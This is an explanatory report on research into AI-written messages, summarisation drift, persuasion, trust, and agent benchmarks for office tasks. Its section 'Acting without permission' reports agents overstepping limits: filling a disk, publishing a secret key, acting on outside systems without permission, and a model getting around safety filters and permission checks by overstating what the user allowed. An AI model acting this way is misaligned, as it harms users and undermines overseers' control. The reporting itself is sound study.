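*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a paper based on the Real-Time survey, finds that a firm's policies and general attitude play an important role in whether its staff use AI. Bick and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that privacy rules, compliance requirements and the consequences of mistakes keep use down among medical secretaries and in tasks such as prescribing treatment. Among chief executives, who rarely need anyone's permission, 79.7 percent use AI. If the explanation is right, some of the gap is due to rules, and an employer could close that part by approving a secure tool. The upper limit on AI use in office correspondence would then depend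 partly on employers' policies.

Many firms seem in no hurry to adopt AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that, on balance, only 4 percent of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* reports that in early 2026 only one in ten employees at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

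Fear of losing their jobs hasn't so far kept people from using generative AI. Hartley and colleagues found that American workers see, on average, a 20 percent chance of losing their job to it within two years, whether or not they use it themselves. Jedlička expects threatened workers to organise against AI, and they still might, but for now many are using it. Some may use it at work even though they would like it banned, because colleagues who use it finish sooner.

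Private messages differ from writing at work because no employer decides whether to use a model, and people may value writing the message themselves. In May 2026, 55 percent of working-age adults used generative AI outside work, but that figure includes help with recipes and homework. Requests for personal writing are popular, which shows that many people accept a chatbot's help with an email or a post. It doesn't show how many would want help with a love letter, or how the recipient would feel. Researchers have studied recipients' reactions in experiments.

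### What surveys and company records leave out

A survey can only record AI use that people notice. Bick and colleagues point out that someone may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI, so they treat their results as a lower bound. People may also not count a summary that appears above an email when they didn't ask for it. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, reported use may fall even as actual use rises.

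Company records avoid this problem, but they cover only the company's own chat windows. They contain nothing about people who don't use the product, and the best-known studies exclude employers' accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) therefore warns that its data understate use in workplaces and education. The records also end when the user copies the text, so the company can't tell whether the user sent a draft unchanged, rewrote it heavily first, or never sent it.

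This leaves contact between models almost unmeasured. When Marta's assistant fills in her parking application and the council's model checks it, a survey might count her and the official as two people who use AI, and a chat log might contain her request. Neither would show that one model read what the other wrote.

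## Experiments on messages written, read or summarised by a model

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft tested its office assistant, Copilot, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Copilot can summarise email threads, flag messages that need a reply and draft answers. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got access to it. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, report that the workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and by an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31 percent, for people who used it in at least half of the weeks.

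The larger figure comes from dividing the average saving by the share of workers whom access turned into regular users, about 36 percent (1.29 / 0.36 = 3.6). This assumes that only those regular users saved time. If occasional users saved some too, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours. The measure of time is also rough. It counts sessions in the email program, and a session can last until someone has gone 15 minutes without opening another email, so part of the saving may come from dealing with email in fewer batches. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same trial, put the saving in time spent reading email at only half an hour a week.

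Regular users still replied to about 14 conversations a week, so they handled a similar amount of email in less time. Their time in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can reorganise their own inboxes but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations have to change before a new technology is much use to them.

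A typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the trial shows what happens when one person in an office gets faster at email. If everyone gets faster, they may all send more. A 45 percent rise in the number of emails would cancel out a 31 percent time saving on each (0.69 × 1.45 ≈ 1). An essay in Business Standard predicts a similar effect, because email led offices to print more paper even though people had expected it to replace paper.

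Some newer evidence suggests that the volume of email is rising, but it is weak. ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compares 10,584 people's computer activity in the 180 days before and after they began using AI. Their time on email rose by 104 percent and on chat and messaging by 145 percent. However, according to Fortune (2026), time on every kind of work rose by at least 27 percent. If those categories cover the whole working day, an eight-hour day would have grown to at least ten hours, and it is hard to believe that AI caused that. People may have turned to AI when their workload grew, or the software may have recorded more of their work in the later period. ActivTrak had no randomly chosen comparison group to rule out these explanations.

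### What gets lost between models

For several years, researchers have studied how a text changes as language models pass it along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. An early example, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), tracked changes in length, difficulty and tone, and warned that a bias too small to notice in one text could grow along the chain.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word news story about library renovations through chains of 100 calls to the model Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous output and an instruction to share the important parts. The story contained 26 details, such as names, dates, percentages and quotations. On average, 8.8 of them survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Half of the hedges and claims disappeared after one step. At the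 end, the researchers asked the model to present the information to a human reader, but this recovered almost none of what had been lost.

People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. Readers who rely on a smooth summary may therefore not notice when something is missing.

The experiment is a harsher test than everyday email, because few messages pass through 100 models, and a model told to share the important parts has arguably done its job if it drops the date of an old parks project. Telling a model to be accurate helps, but someone who just clicks a "summarise" button doesn't ask for accuracy. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which had models translate a text back and forth, found that stricter instructions and less randomness in the output reduced the distortion. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an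 earlier telephone experiment without the instruction to be as accurate as possible, and the meaning faded faster.

A single rewrite by a language model can change how certain a statement sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One radiologist wrote that lung disease might explain a feature of a chest X-ray, but the rewritten sentence gave lung disease as the cause. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5 and 75 percent of the rewrites expressed more or less certainty than the original. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the level of certainty as to lower it. Rewriting findings in the style of a newspaper produced the worst results.

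Another model judged the changes in certainty. Its judgments matched the average human judgment more closely than a typical person's did, but the people agreed only weakly with each other, so the smaller shifts are partly a matter of opinion. Human go-betweens aren't reliable either. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people inflated about 30 percent of scientific findings when reporting them in the media.

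Ghafouri and Ferrara got a slightly different result with ten versions of a text about sweeteners, which ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, the tentative versions had become more certain and the most certain ones less so, leaving all ten at a similar, moderate level of confidence. The two results are compatible if scientists and radiologists mostly write tentatively to begin with.

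Summaries can also make a conclusion broader than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. For example, a summary might say that a treatment helps patients when the original said that it helped some patients in one trial. The tested models are now old, but the newer ones among them tended to do worse than their predecessors, and Belem and colleagues found a related problem in models from 2026.

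### Back to the permit appeal

Hellström's permit appeal involves only two steps, in which one model expands a citizen's complaints and another condenses them. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions on it, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words. A fresh copy of the model then read the argument and chose which of the five positions it expressed. Across 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 recovered the original position 59 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

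Strong positions stayed the same at least 98 percent of the time, but mild ones did so only about 14 percent of the time. Around 82 percent of the mild positions became strong ones on the same side. GPT-5.4 completely reversed the position in about 2 percent of all cases.

To find out which step caused the errors, nine people read 100 of the arguments, all about whether the world should abandon AI. Some of the arguments already expressed the wrong position, and the model that read them made further mistakes. Individual readers agreed with the group's majority 74 percent of the time, and the model did so 47 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because each reader's own vote counted towards the majority. It also covers only one proposition.

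The older GPT-4.1 preserved 69 percent of positions under the same conditions, so a newer model didn't automatically do better. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its work and let it reason for longer, its score rose to 78 percent, though it became worse at preserving neutral positions.

These measurements give a rough idea of what might happen to the citizen's appeal.

| What the citizen means | Nearest measurement | What the committee might read |
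|---|---|---|
| I strongly oppose this refusal | Liu and colleagues: 98 percent of strong disagreement survives | The same |
| I mildly disagree with it | Liu and colleagues: about 14 percent of mild disagreement survives | Usually, strong opposition |
| The neighbours got permission for the same extension | Ghafouri and Ferrara: half of the claims disappear in one step | About an even chance that the point is there |
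| As far as I know, it is the same size | Belem and colleagues: one model made 20 percent of medical sentences more certain in one rewrite | A 20 to 36 percent chance that it sounds more certain |

The range in the last row covers two rewrites. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of raising the certainty, the chance that at least one of them did would be 36 percent (1 − 0.8²). But the same calculation gives 67 percent for five rewrites, and Belem and colleagues measured 40 percent, so the true figure for two is probably below 36 percent.

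An outraged citizen would therefore convey the outrage but might lose the best argument. The estimate for the neighbours' extension could be too optimistic, because shortening 50 pages requires much heavier cuts than shortening a news story. It could also be too pessimistic, because a planning committee might tell its model to list every comparison with another property. The citizen could avoid most of these problems by sending the committee the original bullet list.

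### How a draft changes its author

In a large British experiment, people usually left a model's draft of their opinion unedited. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, their bullet points or just a rating of how much they agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They edited it 23 percent of the time, and usually only slightly. In 63 percent of cases they preferred it to their own text, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

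Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had helped with. On scales of 0 to 100, they rated the assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. They also rated the writers of those paragraphs 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The writers welcomed the improvement in clarity, but most didn't want to seem more extreme.

Some of the changes could help people whom readers usually underestimate. Assistance multiplied the odds that a reader took the writer for a native English speaker by about 4, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 80 percent. Someone who writes to a landlord in a second language may therefore get a fairer hearing, though the landlord also learns less about who is writing.

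Removing the distortions while keeping the benefits proved hard. Warning writers about the distortions did not reliably change how often they edited the drafts or preferred them. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce how much more extreme the drafts were. Röttger and colleagues then trained further models to pick drafts that distorted less. The drafts they picked did distort less, but writers were less willing to accept them.

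The gradual scenario requires people to stop checking what models write for them. This experiment shows that a draft can easily go out almost unchanged, but not that the writers failed to read it. They may have read every word and agreed with it, and they might check more carefully when writing to an employer than in an online study.

The assisted paragraphs also resembled each other more. Readers' ratings varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities that Röttger and colleagues measured, partly because the model changed weak writing the most. People whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained less than 3. This makes it harder to tell a hesitant opinion from a firm one, though a teacher might see it as help for the students who need it most.

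Models can also push people towards one culture's writing habits. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics connected with their own culture, with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more time and led the Indians to write in a more Western style. The model was an older one that suggested words as people typed. Röttger and colleagues tested newer models, but only with British writers, so their results can't show whether these models have a weaker effect on Indian writers.

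### Changing people's minds

A writing assistant can influence the writer as well as the reader. In an experiment from the time of GPT-3, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to argue for one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites evidence that slanted assistants can change people's views on a range of social issues, often without their noticing.

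Most people don't use a deliberately slanted assistant, so it matters whether ordinary models have a slant of their own. *IssueBench* (2025) tests this with about 2.5 million requests for writing help, which combine 212 political issues with wording from real conversations. On a set of 20 issues, all the models tested leaned in the same direction. Small slants from a person's relatives, newspaper and council may cancel out if they differ, but a slant shared by everybody's writing assistant wouldn't, even if its effect on each message were tiny.

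Models can be far more persuasive when persuasion is their task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

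Debaters who practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place still trailed it by 4.1 points. But the AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and take about a minute and a half over each, as the debaters did. Without these limits, it sent almost 300 words at a time, almost instantly, and it seems to have won by supplying more information.

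In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to the charity Save the Children.

These results apply more directly to a company's sales chat than to ordinary correspondence. Someone writing a letter can spend all evening on it, so the model's speed matters less. The advantage may also shrink if the recipient's own model reduces 300 words of argument to two lines. But an insurer or a political party can now afford to have a patient, well-informed conversation with every customer or voter, which it never could with human staff. Participants in the policy experiments gave their second rating just after the conversation, so the figures don't show whether they still held the new opinion a month later.

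### Trust depends on what readers know

In further tests by Röttger and colleagues, 8,798 readers trusted writers more when a model had helped them write. But telling readers about the model tends to reduce their trust. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), it did so in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, even among people who already suspected that AI had been used. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which attributes these experiments to Schilke and Reimann, adds that trust fell less among people with a positive view of AI. It also describes a study in which an AI label did not change readers' trust in the quality of a text but made them think its author less qualified.

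The amount of detail in the disclosure may matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no label, a one-line label or a detailed label explaining how AI had contributed. Only the detailed label reduced their trust, though both labels made them check the sources more. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line label. The extra checking is a benefit, at least if the article contains mistakes.

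*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people close to them. Readers seem to take the use of AI as a lack of effort. This matters far more in a letter of condolence, where effort is much of the point, than in a letter to the gas company. Resistance to the gradual scenario may therefore last longest among friends and families.

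These findings give people a reason to use a model without saying so. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) notes that readers are increasingly unable to recognise AI text without a label. The loss of trust can't slow the hand-over to models much if most senders don't disclose that they used one and readers can't tell.

Readers may also become suspicious of everyone. Research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that the loss of trust appears when people believe that some texts come from AI and others don't. That is now true of email. If models eventually write nearly everything, the distrust might fade because using one would no longer set anyone apart. Or people might come to distrust all written messages and phone each other about anything important.

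### When a model reads the inbox first

Little is known about what happens to an email when a model reads it before the recipient does. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro bases her advice in *The strangeness of writing e-mails for AI agents instead of human colleagues* on informal tests of Copilot. The tests had no comparison group, so they are more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence.

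In the tests, summaries preserved an exact date better than "end of next week". A request that named a document and a deadline could be listed as a task, while a remark that it would be nice to get something sorted might not be. Rodriguez Louro warns that if a junior employee softens a request out of respect, it may therefore end up at the bottom of a senior colleague's list. This is plausible, since hedges were among the first things to disappear in the telephone experiments.

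Blunter writing would help with a model but might offend a person, and the sender often can't tell which will read the email first. Rodriguez Louro cites a survey in which only 18 percent of Australian workers used generative AI every day, so a blunt request to a colleague in Perth would still usually reach a human reader first.

A model may also have to decide whose request matters most. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor whom researchers ask for an article, a dataset or a CV. Every model granted a request that arrived on its own. When they had to choose between two people, three large models favoured applicants from poorer countries, while two small ones favoured applicants from the Global North (mostly rich countries). Most of the models also preferred doctoral students to undergraduates and professors.

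This was a simulation with invented requests, and a real professor could send the article to everyone. But people's attention is limited, and an assistant that ranks 200 emails has to put some of them last. Two people who send the same request to the same department might then be treated differently because the recipients use different products. Neither the senders nor the recipients would have an obvious way to find out.

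### Years of use by everyone

Most of these experiments measured the effect of one session on people surrounded by others who still wrote for themselves. Some of the effects could fade or reverse if those others also used a model. For example, assisted writers seem more confident, and readers respond to that. If everybody's letters sound confident, readers may learn to ignore the tone and look for other signs of conviction, such as whether the writer turned up in person.

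Habits can also change during a trial. In the Copilot trial, 55 percent of the workers with access used it in a typical week at the start, but only about 37 percent did in the last two months. Copilot was new at the time, and a better tool might have kept more of them using it.

The loss of skill that Hellström fears would take even longer to appear. *Reactive Writers* cites recent research suggesting that writing assistants encourage mental shortcuts, which undermine what people normally learn by writing. But someone may learn less from one essay without becoming a worse writer. Researchers would have to follow people for ten years to find out whether ten years of drafting with a model makes them worse writers, and by then the models would have changed many times.

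It is easier to study what happens when a whole group starts using a model. Researchers could give an assistant to everyone in some offices and nobody in others, then measure how many emails each office sends and how long people spend reading them. Dillon and colleagues came closest to this by comparing workers according to how many of their close coworkers had Copilot. They found no clear difference, but even in the group with more access, an average of only 37 percent of close coworkers had it. An office where everyone had it would be a better test, although most of its customers and suppliers would still be outside the experiment.

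## Trials of language models acting on people's behalf

To claim travel expenses, an employee reads the company's rules, finds the receipts, matches them to bank charges, fills in a form and asks a colleague about any discrepancies. Very little of this is writing, but agents have to complete whole tasks like this one to run the routine business of offices and households.

### An expense claim from start to finish

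*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) from XLANG Lab and its collaborators. One of its 108 tasks is an expense claim, which the agent completes on a virtual desktop computer with imitation websites for email, banking and office chat. The agent has to find the employee's details in an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent should do. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the employee can clear up, and a simulated employee answers if the agent asks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld.

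Each task has a list of checkpoints, 27 on average. An agent fully completes a task if the result meets all of them, while the partial score gives credit for each one met. If the checkpoints count equally, a result that meets 26 of 27 gets a partial score of 96 percent but isn't a full completion. Someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result needs full completion.

In June 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8 percent. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percent. The leading agents had completed about 80 percent of the original two-minute tasks. On the new benchmark, GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than about two and three-quarter hours.

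The agents failed because they forgot instructions, overlooked messages that arrived while they were working, or guessed when they should have asked. They seldom failed because they couldn't click the right button or write code. In some of the weaker attempts at a visa application, the agent submitted it without the required financial evidence, although it only had to ask the user for it. Less than 7 percent of the agents' activity went toward recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

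Some tasks that people find easy were hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 11 percent were easy for the agents and 44 percent were hard. In one of the hard tasks, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page. The agent locates the close button in a screenshot and clicks, but by then the button has moved.

Most household errands are shorter and simpler than these tasks. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the simpler, single-app tasks in AndroidWorld, a smartphone benchmark, leave little room to measure further improvement in specialised agents. Ordering Marta's door seal is more like those tasks than like a visa application. But an agent saves little time on a two-minute errand if it fails one time in five and its owner has to check every result.

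### Scores since June

Newer models do better, but most of their published scores come from different versions of the test. Steel.dev, a vendor that lists published results, warns that the June and August versions differ in tasks and grading. OpenAI and Google used only the part of the August version that runs offline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a run on the August tasks with further corrections, some of which Anthropic had proposed to the benchmark's creators. Snorkel AI, which tested several models itself, is one of those creators.

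| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Who ran the test, and on which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 percent | 54.8 percent | The benchmark's creators, June version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 percent | 68.3 percent | Snorkel AI, version not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6 percent | 75.4 percent | Anthropic, corrected August version |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 percent | 77.9 percent | Anthropic, corrected August version |
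| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6 percent | OpenAI, offline part of the August version |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2 percent | Google, offline part of the August version, best of three runs |

The two rows for Claude Opus 5 show how much the conditions matter. The model completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks in Anthropic's run than in Snorkel's. Anthropic had also tested it on an earlier version of the benchmark, where its partial score was 70.6 percent. Its later score of 75.4 percent was nearly 5 points higher because of changes to the tasks and grading, together with chance.

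Comparing Astra's 72.6 percent with the 20.6 percent from June would be a worse mistake, because the first is a partial score and the second counts only fully completed tasks. The results do support the more modest conclusion that, within a few months, the best agents went from fully completing about a fifth of the tasks to somewhere between 30 and 40 percent, and still got something wrong in more than half.

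They also became faster and possibly much cheaper. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June an attempt with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72, and 20.6 percent of attempts fully completed the task, so each full completion cost about $350. A person paid $30 an hour would do the median task for $48. Simular, another of the benchmark's creators, has since reported that its own agent costs $15.70 per attempt and completes 28 percent of tasks, or about $56 per full completion. Models can write a page of prose for almost nothing, but they are only starting to do an afternoon's paperwork that cheaply. These figures also leave out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

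### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on work that clients had paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the collection has 240 projects from 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and earned them more than $140,000. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and paid a little under $600. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

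The best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1 percent, a difference of less than one project.) Some of the improvement may come from the newer setup, which gave agents better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project.

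At a rate of 15.8 percent, about five projects in six still fell short. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a differently shaped stone. Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs that hold the stone looked carelessly made. In another, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, and a client who looked only at that might have paid for it, but the 3D model was crude and had no surface textures.

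The projects include a lot of design, animation and audio, so the low success rate is weak evidence about whether agents can manage correspondence and forms. It is also a poor guide to which jobs agents could take over entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents that score better on such tests to be more useful, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The agent starts with a written brief and all the files, whereas a freelancer may first have to find the client and then work out what a vague request means.

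Unlike in *OSWorld 2.0*, agents did no worse on freelance projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety explains that current models can't do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, but may finish coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The time horizon, which measures progress by how long tasks take people, therefore doesn't work well for freelance work.

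### When every step has to work

Most processes consist of several steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance that all *n* steps succeed = *p*ⁿ

If each step of a ten-step process succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Raising the success rate per step to 99 percent raises the overall rate to about 90 percent.

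| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 8 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 61 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent |

This is why an agent can seem excellent when someone watches it do one thing and still be unfit to run a process.

Errors cluster in some documents. A misread instruction can spoil six parts of one document, while another comes out perfect. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on more than 1,200 legal tasks, each with a list of between 23 and 194 requirements. On average, the model met 90.8 percent of the requirements. If the errors had been independent, it would have had about an 11 percent chance of meeting every requirement on the shortest list, and about a 0.5 percent chance on the median list of 56. It actually met every requirement on 19.1 percent of all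 tasks, because the errors were concentrated in some of the documents.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because it gives the fiftieth step the same chance of success as the first. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* lost track of earlier information during long tasks. A success rate measured on short tasks would overstate how well such an agent does later in a long one.

Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to end the same way. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and research tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded on 77.8 percent of attempts. Over three attempts at each task, it succeeded every time on 79 tasks (73.1 percent), failed every time on 20, and had mixed results on 9. If its errors had been independent, it would have succeeded all three times on only 47 percent of the tasks, and at least once on 99 percent rather than the actual 81.5 percent.

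This mostly helps people decide what to delegate. As long as its tasks stay the same, a firm can find out which ones an agent handles well and leave the others to people. But it also means that an agent that has failed a task will rarely succeed when told to try again.

### What checking adds

Suppose a council uses agents to process 1,000 parking permits. Each permit takes ten steps, and each step has a 95 percent chance of success. About 600 permits come out right and 400 wrong. If an official reviews the finished permits and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, staff have to redo about 320, and about 80 go out wrong.

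The council could instead check every step and correct 80 percent of the errors on the spot. That would raise the success rate per step from 95 to 99 percent, so about 96 permits would be wrong. Nobody would have to redo a whole application, but the council would need 10,000 small checks instead of 1,000 large ones. If the council checked permits only at the end, and the official got bored and caught only 40 percent of the bad ones, 240 would go out wrong.

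Having another model check the work helps up to a point. In the freelance tests, agents tended to overrate their own work, and results improved when a critic model opened their files and compared them with the brief. However, when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an automated one, it accepted far too much of the newest models' work. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. Clients would therefore have rejected at least 65 percent of the work it approved.

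The automated judge had agreed with people about earlier models because the researchers had adjusted it to do so. It still ranked the newer models in roughly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them. But to detect the fake bathroom picture, the judge had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and like the agents it judged, it was bad at operating that kind of software. When the model checking the work has the same weakness as the model doing it, the check adds much less protection than you would expect from the checker's average accuracy.

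### A shop with an AI manager

Benchmarks rarely test how models deal with customers who haggle. In 2025 Anthropic let an agent called Claudius, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, Claudius could keep notes on the shop's finances, contact a wholesaler and talk to customers through the office chat system. The shop lost money, and, according to The Decoder, employees persuaded Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

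For a second trial, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. It gave Claudius more tools, including payment links that let it collect payment before ordering, and a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, to increase the pressure on it to perform. The business became profitable. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, though The Decoder calls the manager's results mixed and reports that the manager struggled with authority.

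Because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the management together, the trial can't show which change made the difference. Some of the changes would have helped the old model too. Requiring payment in advance, for example, protects even a gullible shopkeeper. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such changes to be necessary, but the example also suggests that some can be made quickly and cheaply.

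A trial like this is useful for revealing failures that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark, because participants are free to do as they like. It is much less useful for estimating how common those failures would be elsewhere. The customers worked for an AI company, and some may have enjoyed outwitting its product more than ordinary customers would. Anthropic's partner in the first trial, Andon Labs, has since opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. These could better show how agents deal with ordinary customers, but so far the evidence is mainly anecdotal. In one anecdote, relayed by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, the café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs in its first week of stocking up.

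### Agents in the inbox

At the company Straive, Anand invited colleagues to email him any question or task, and had his AI agents answer using his knowledge and files. The agents found an arithmetic error in a sales pitch and identified an expert among his contacts whom he wouldn't have thought of. When a colleague asked why a slide was blank, they found that its text was white on a white background and recommended a better slide for the meeting. Anand thinks the agents often answer better than he does because they are faster and more patient.

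The experiment succeeded in a real office, but Anand was reporting on his own work, and the colleagues knew they were taking part. Mistakes in these tasks were also unlikely to do much harm. If an agent recommended the wrong slide, for example, the colleague would probably notice before the meeting.

An agent that tried to sell software had less success. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes a sales email from "Elif" about a tool for sorting proposed changes to computer code. The email showed a good understanding of his blog, so he replied and asked how many customers the product had. Elif answered that there were none and identified itself as an AI agent working for a researcher in Arizona. Danjou found the exchange more useful than most sales emails from people. The product had launched only a week earlier, so its lack of customers is weak evidence of how well agents sell.

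The writer of AI Weirdness received six emails from an agent within a minute. The extra five took the agent's owner almost no effort, but the recipient had to deal with all six.

These cases show that agents can already conduct useful correspondence without a person writing each reply, but they can't show how often this goes well. Danjou suspects that Elif may have sent 500 personalised pitches that day, and anyone who deleted theirs would have had little reason to write about it.

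### Acting without permission

Sometimes an agent does more than its user wanted when a careful assistant would have stopped and asked. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent that needed audio files downloaded 372 megabytes onto a computer with only 398 free, and eventually filled the disk. Another published a software project with a secret access key that someone had left in one of the files. A third repeatedly shut down a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

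In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories acted on outside computer systems without permission. Agents can therefore cause serious trouble, and people cannot yet trust them to act without approval where a mistake would do a lot of harm. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", and says the disclosure of such incidents has made it less certain.

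Newer models may be better at staying within their limits. OpenAI built a test based on one of the incidents. In the test, agents faced difficult or impossible tasks without the product's usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model that behaves well in one kind of situation may not in another.

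Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model, while trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had allowed. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses, or fewer than 100 in every million.

The importance of such a rate depends on what the agent can access. An agent that can spend up to €50 at three shops can't do Marta much harm, even if it occasionally ignores its instructions. One that can change the council's records could do much more harm, and an official who reads only the finished permits might never see those changes.

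## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its tests are mainly programming and AI research tasks, so they are better evidence about the rapid scenario than expense claims are.

### Time horizons

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It first times skilled people on each task, which can take them anything from a second to 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance. The curve has this form:

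chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^k)

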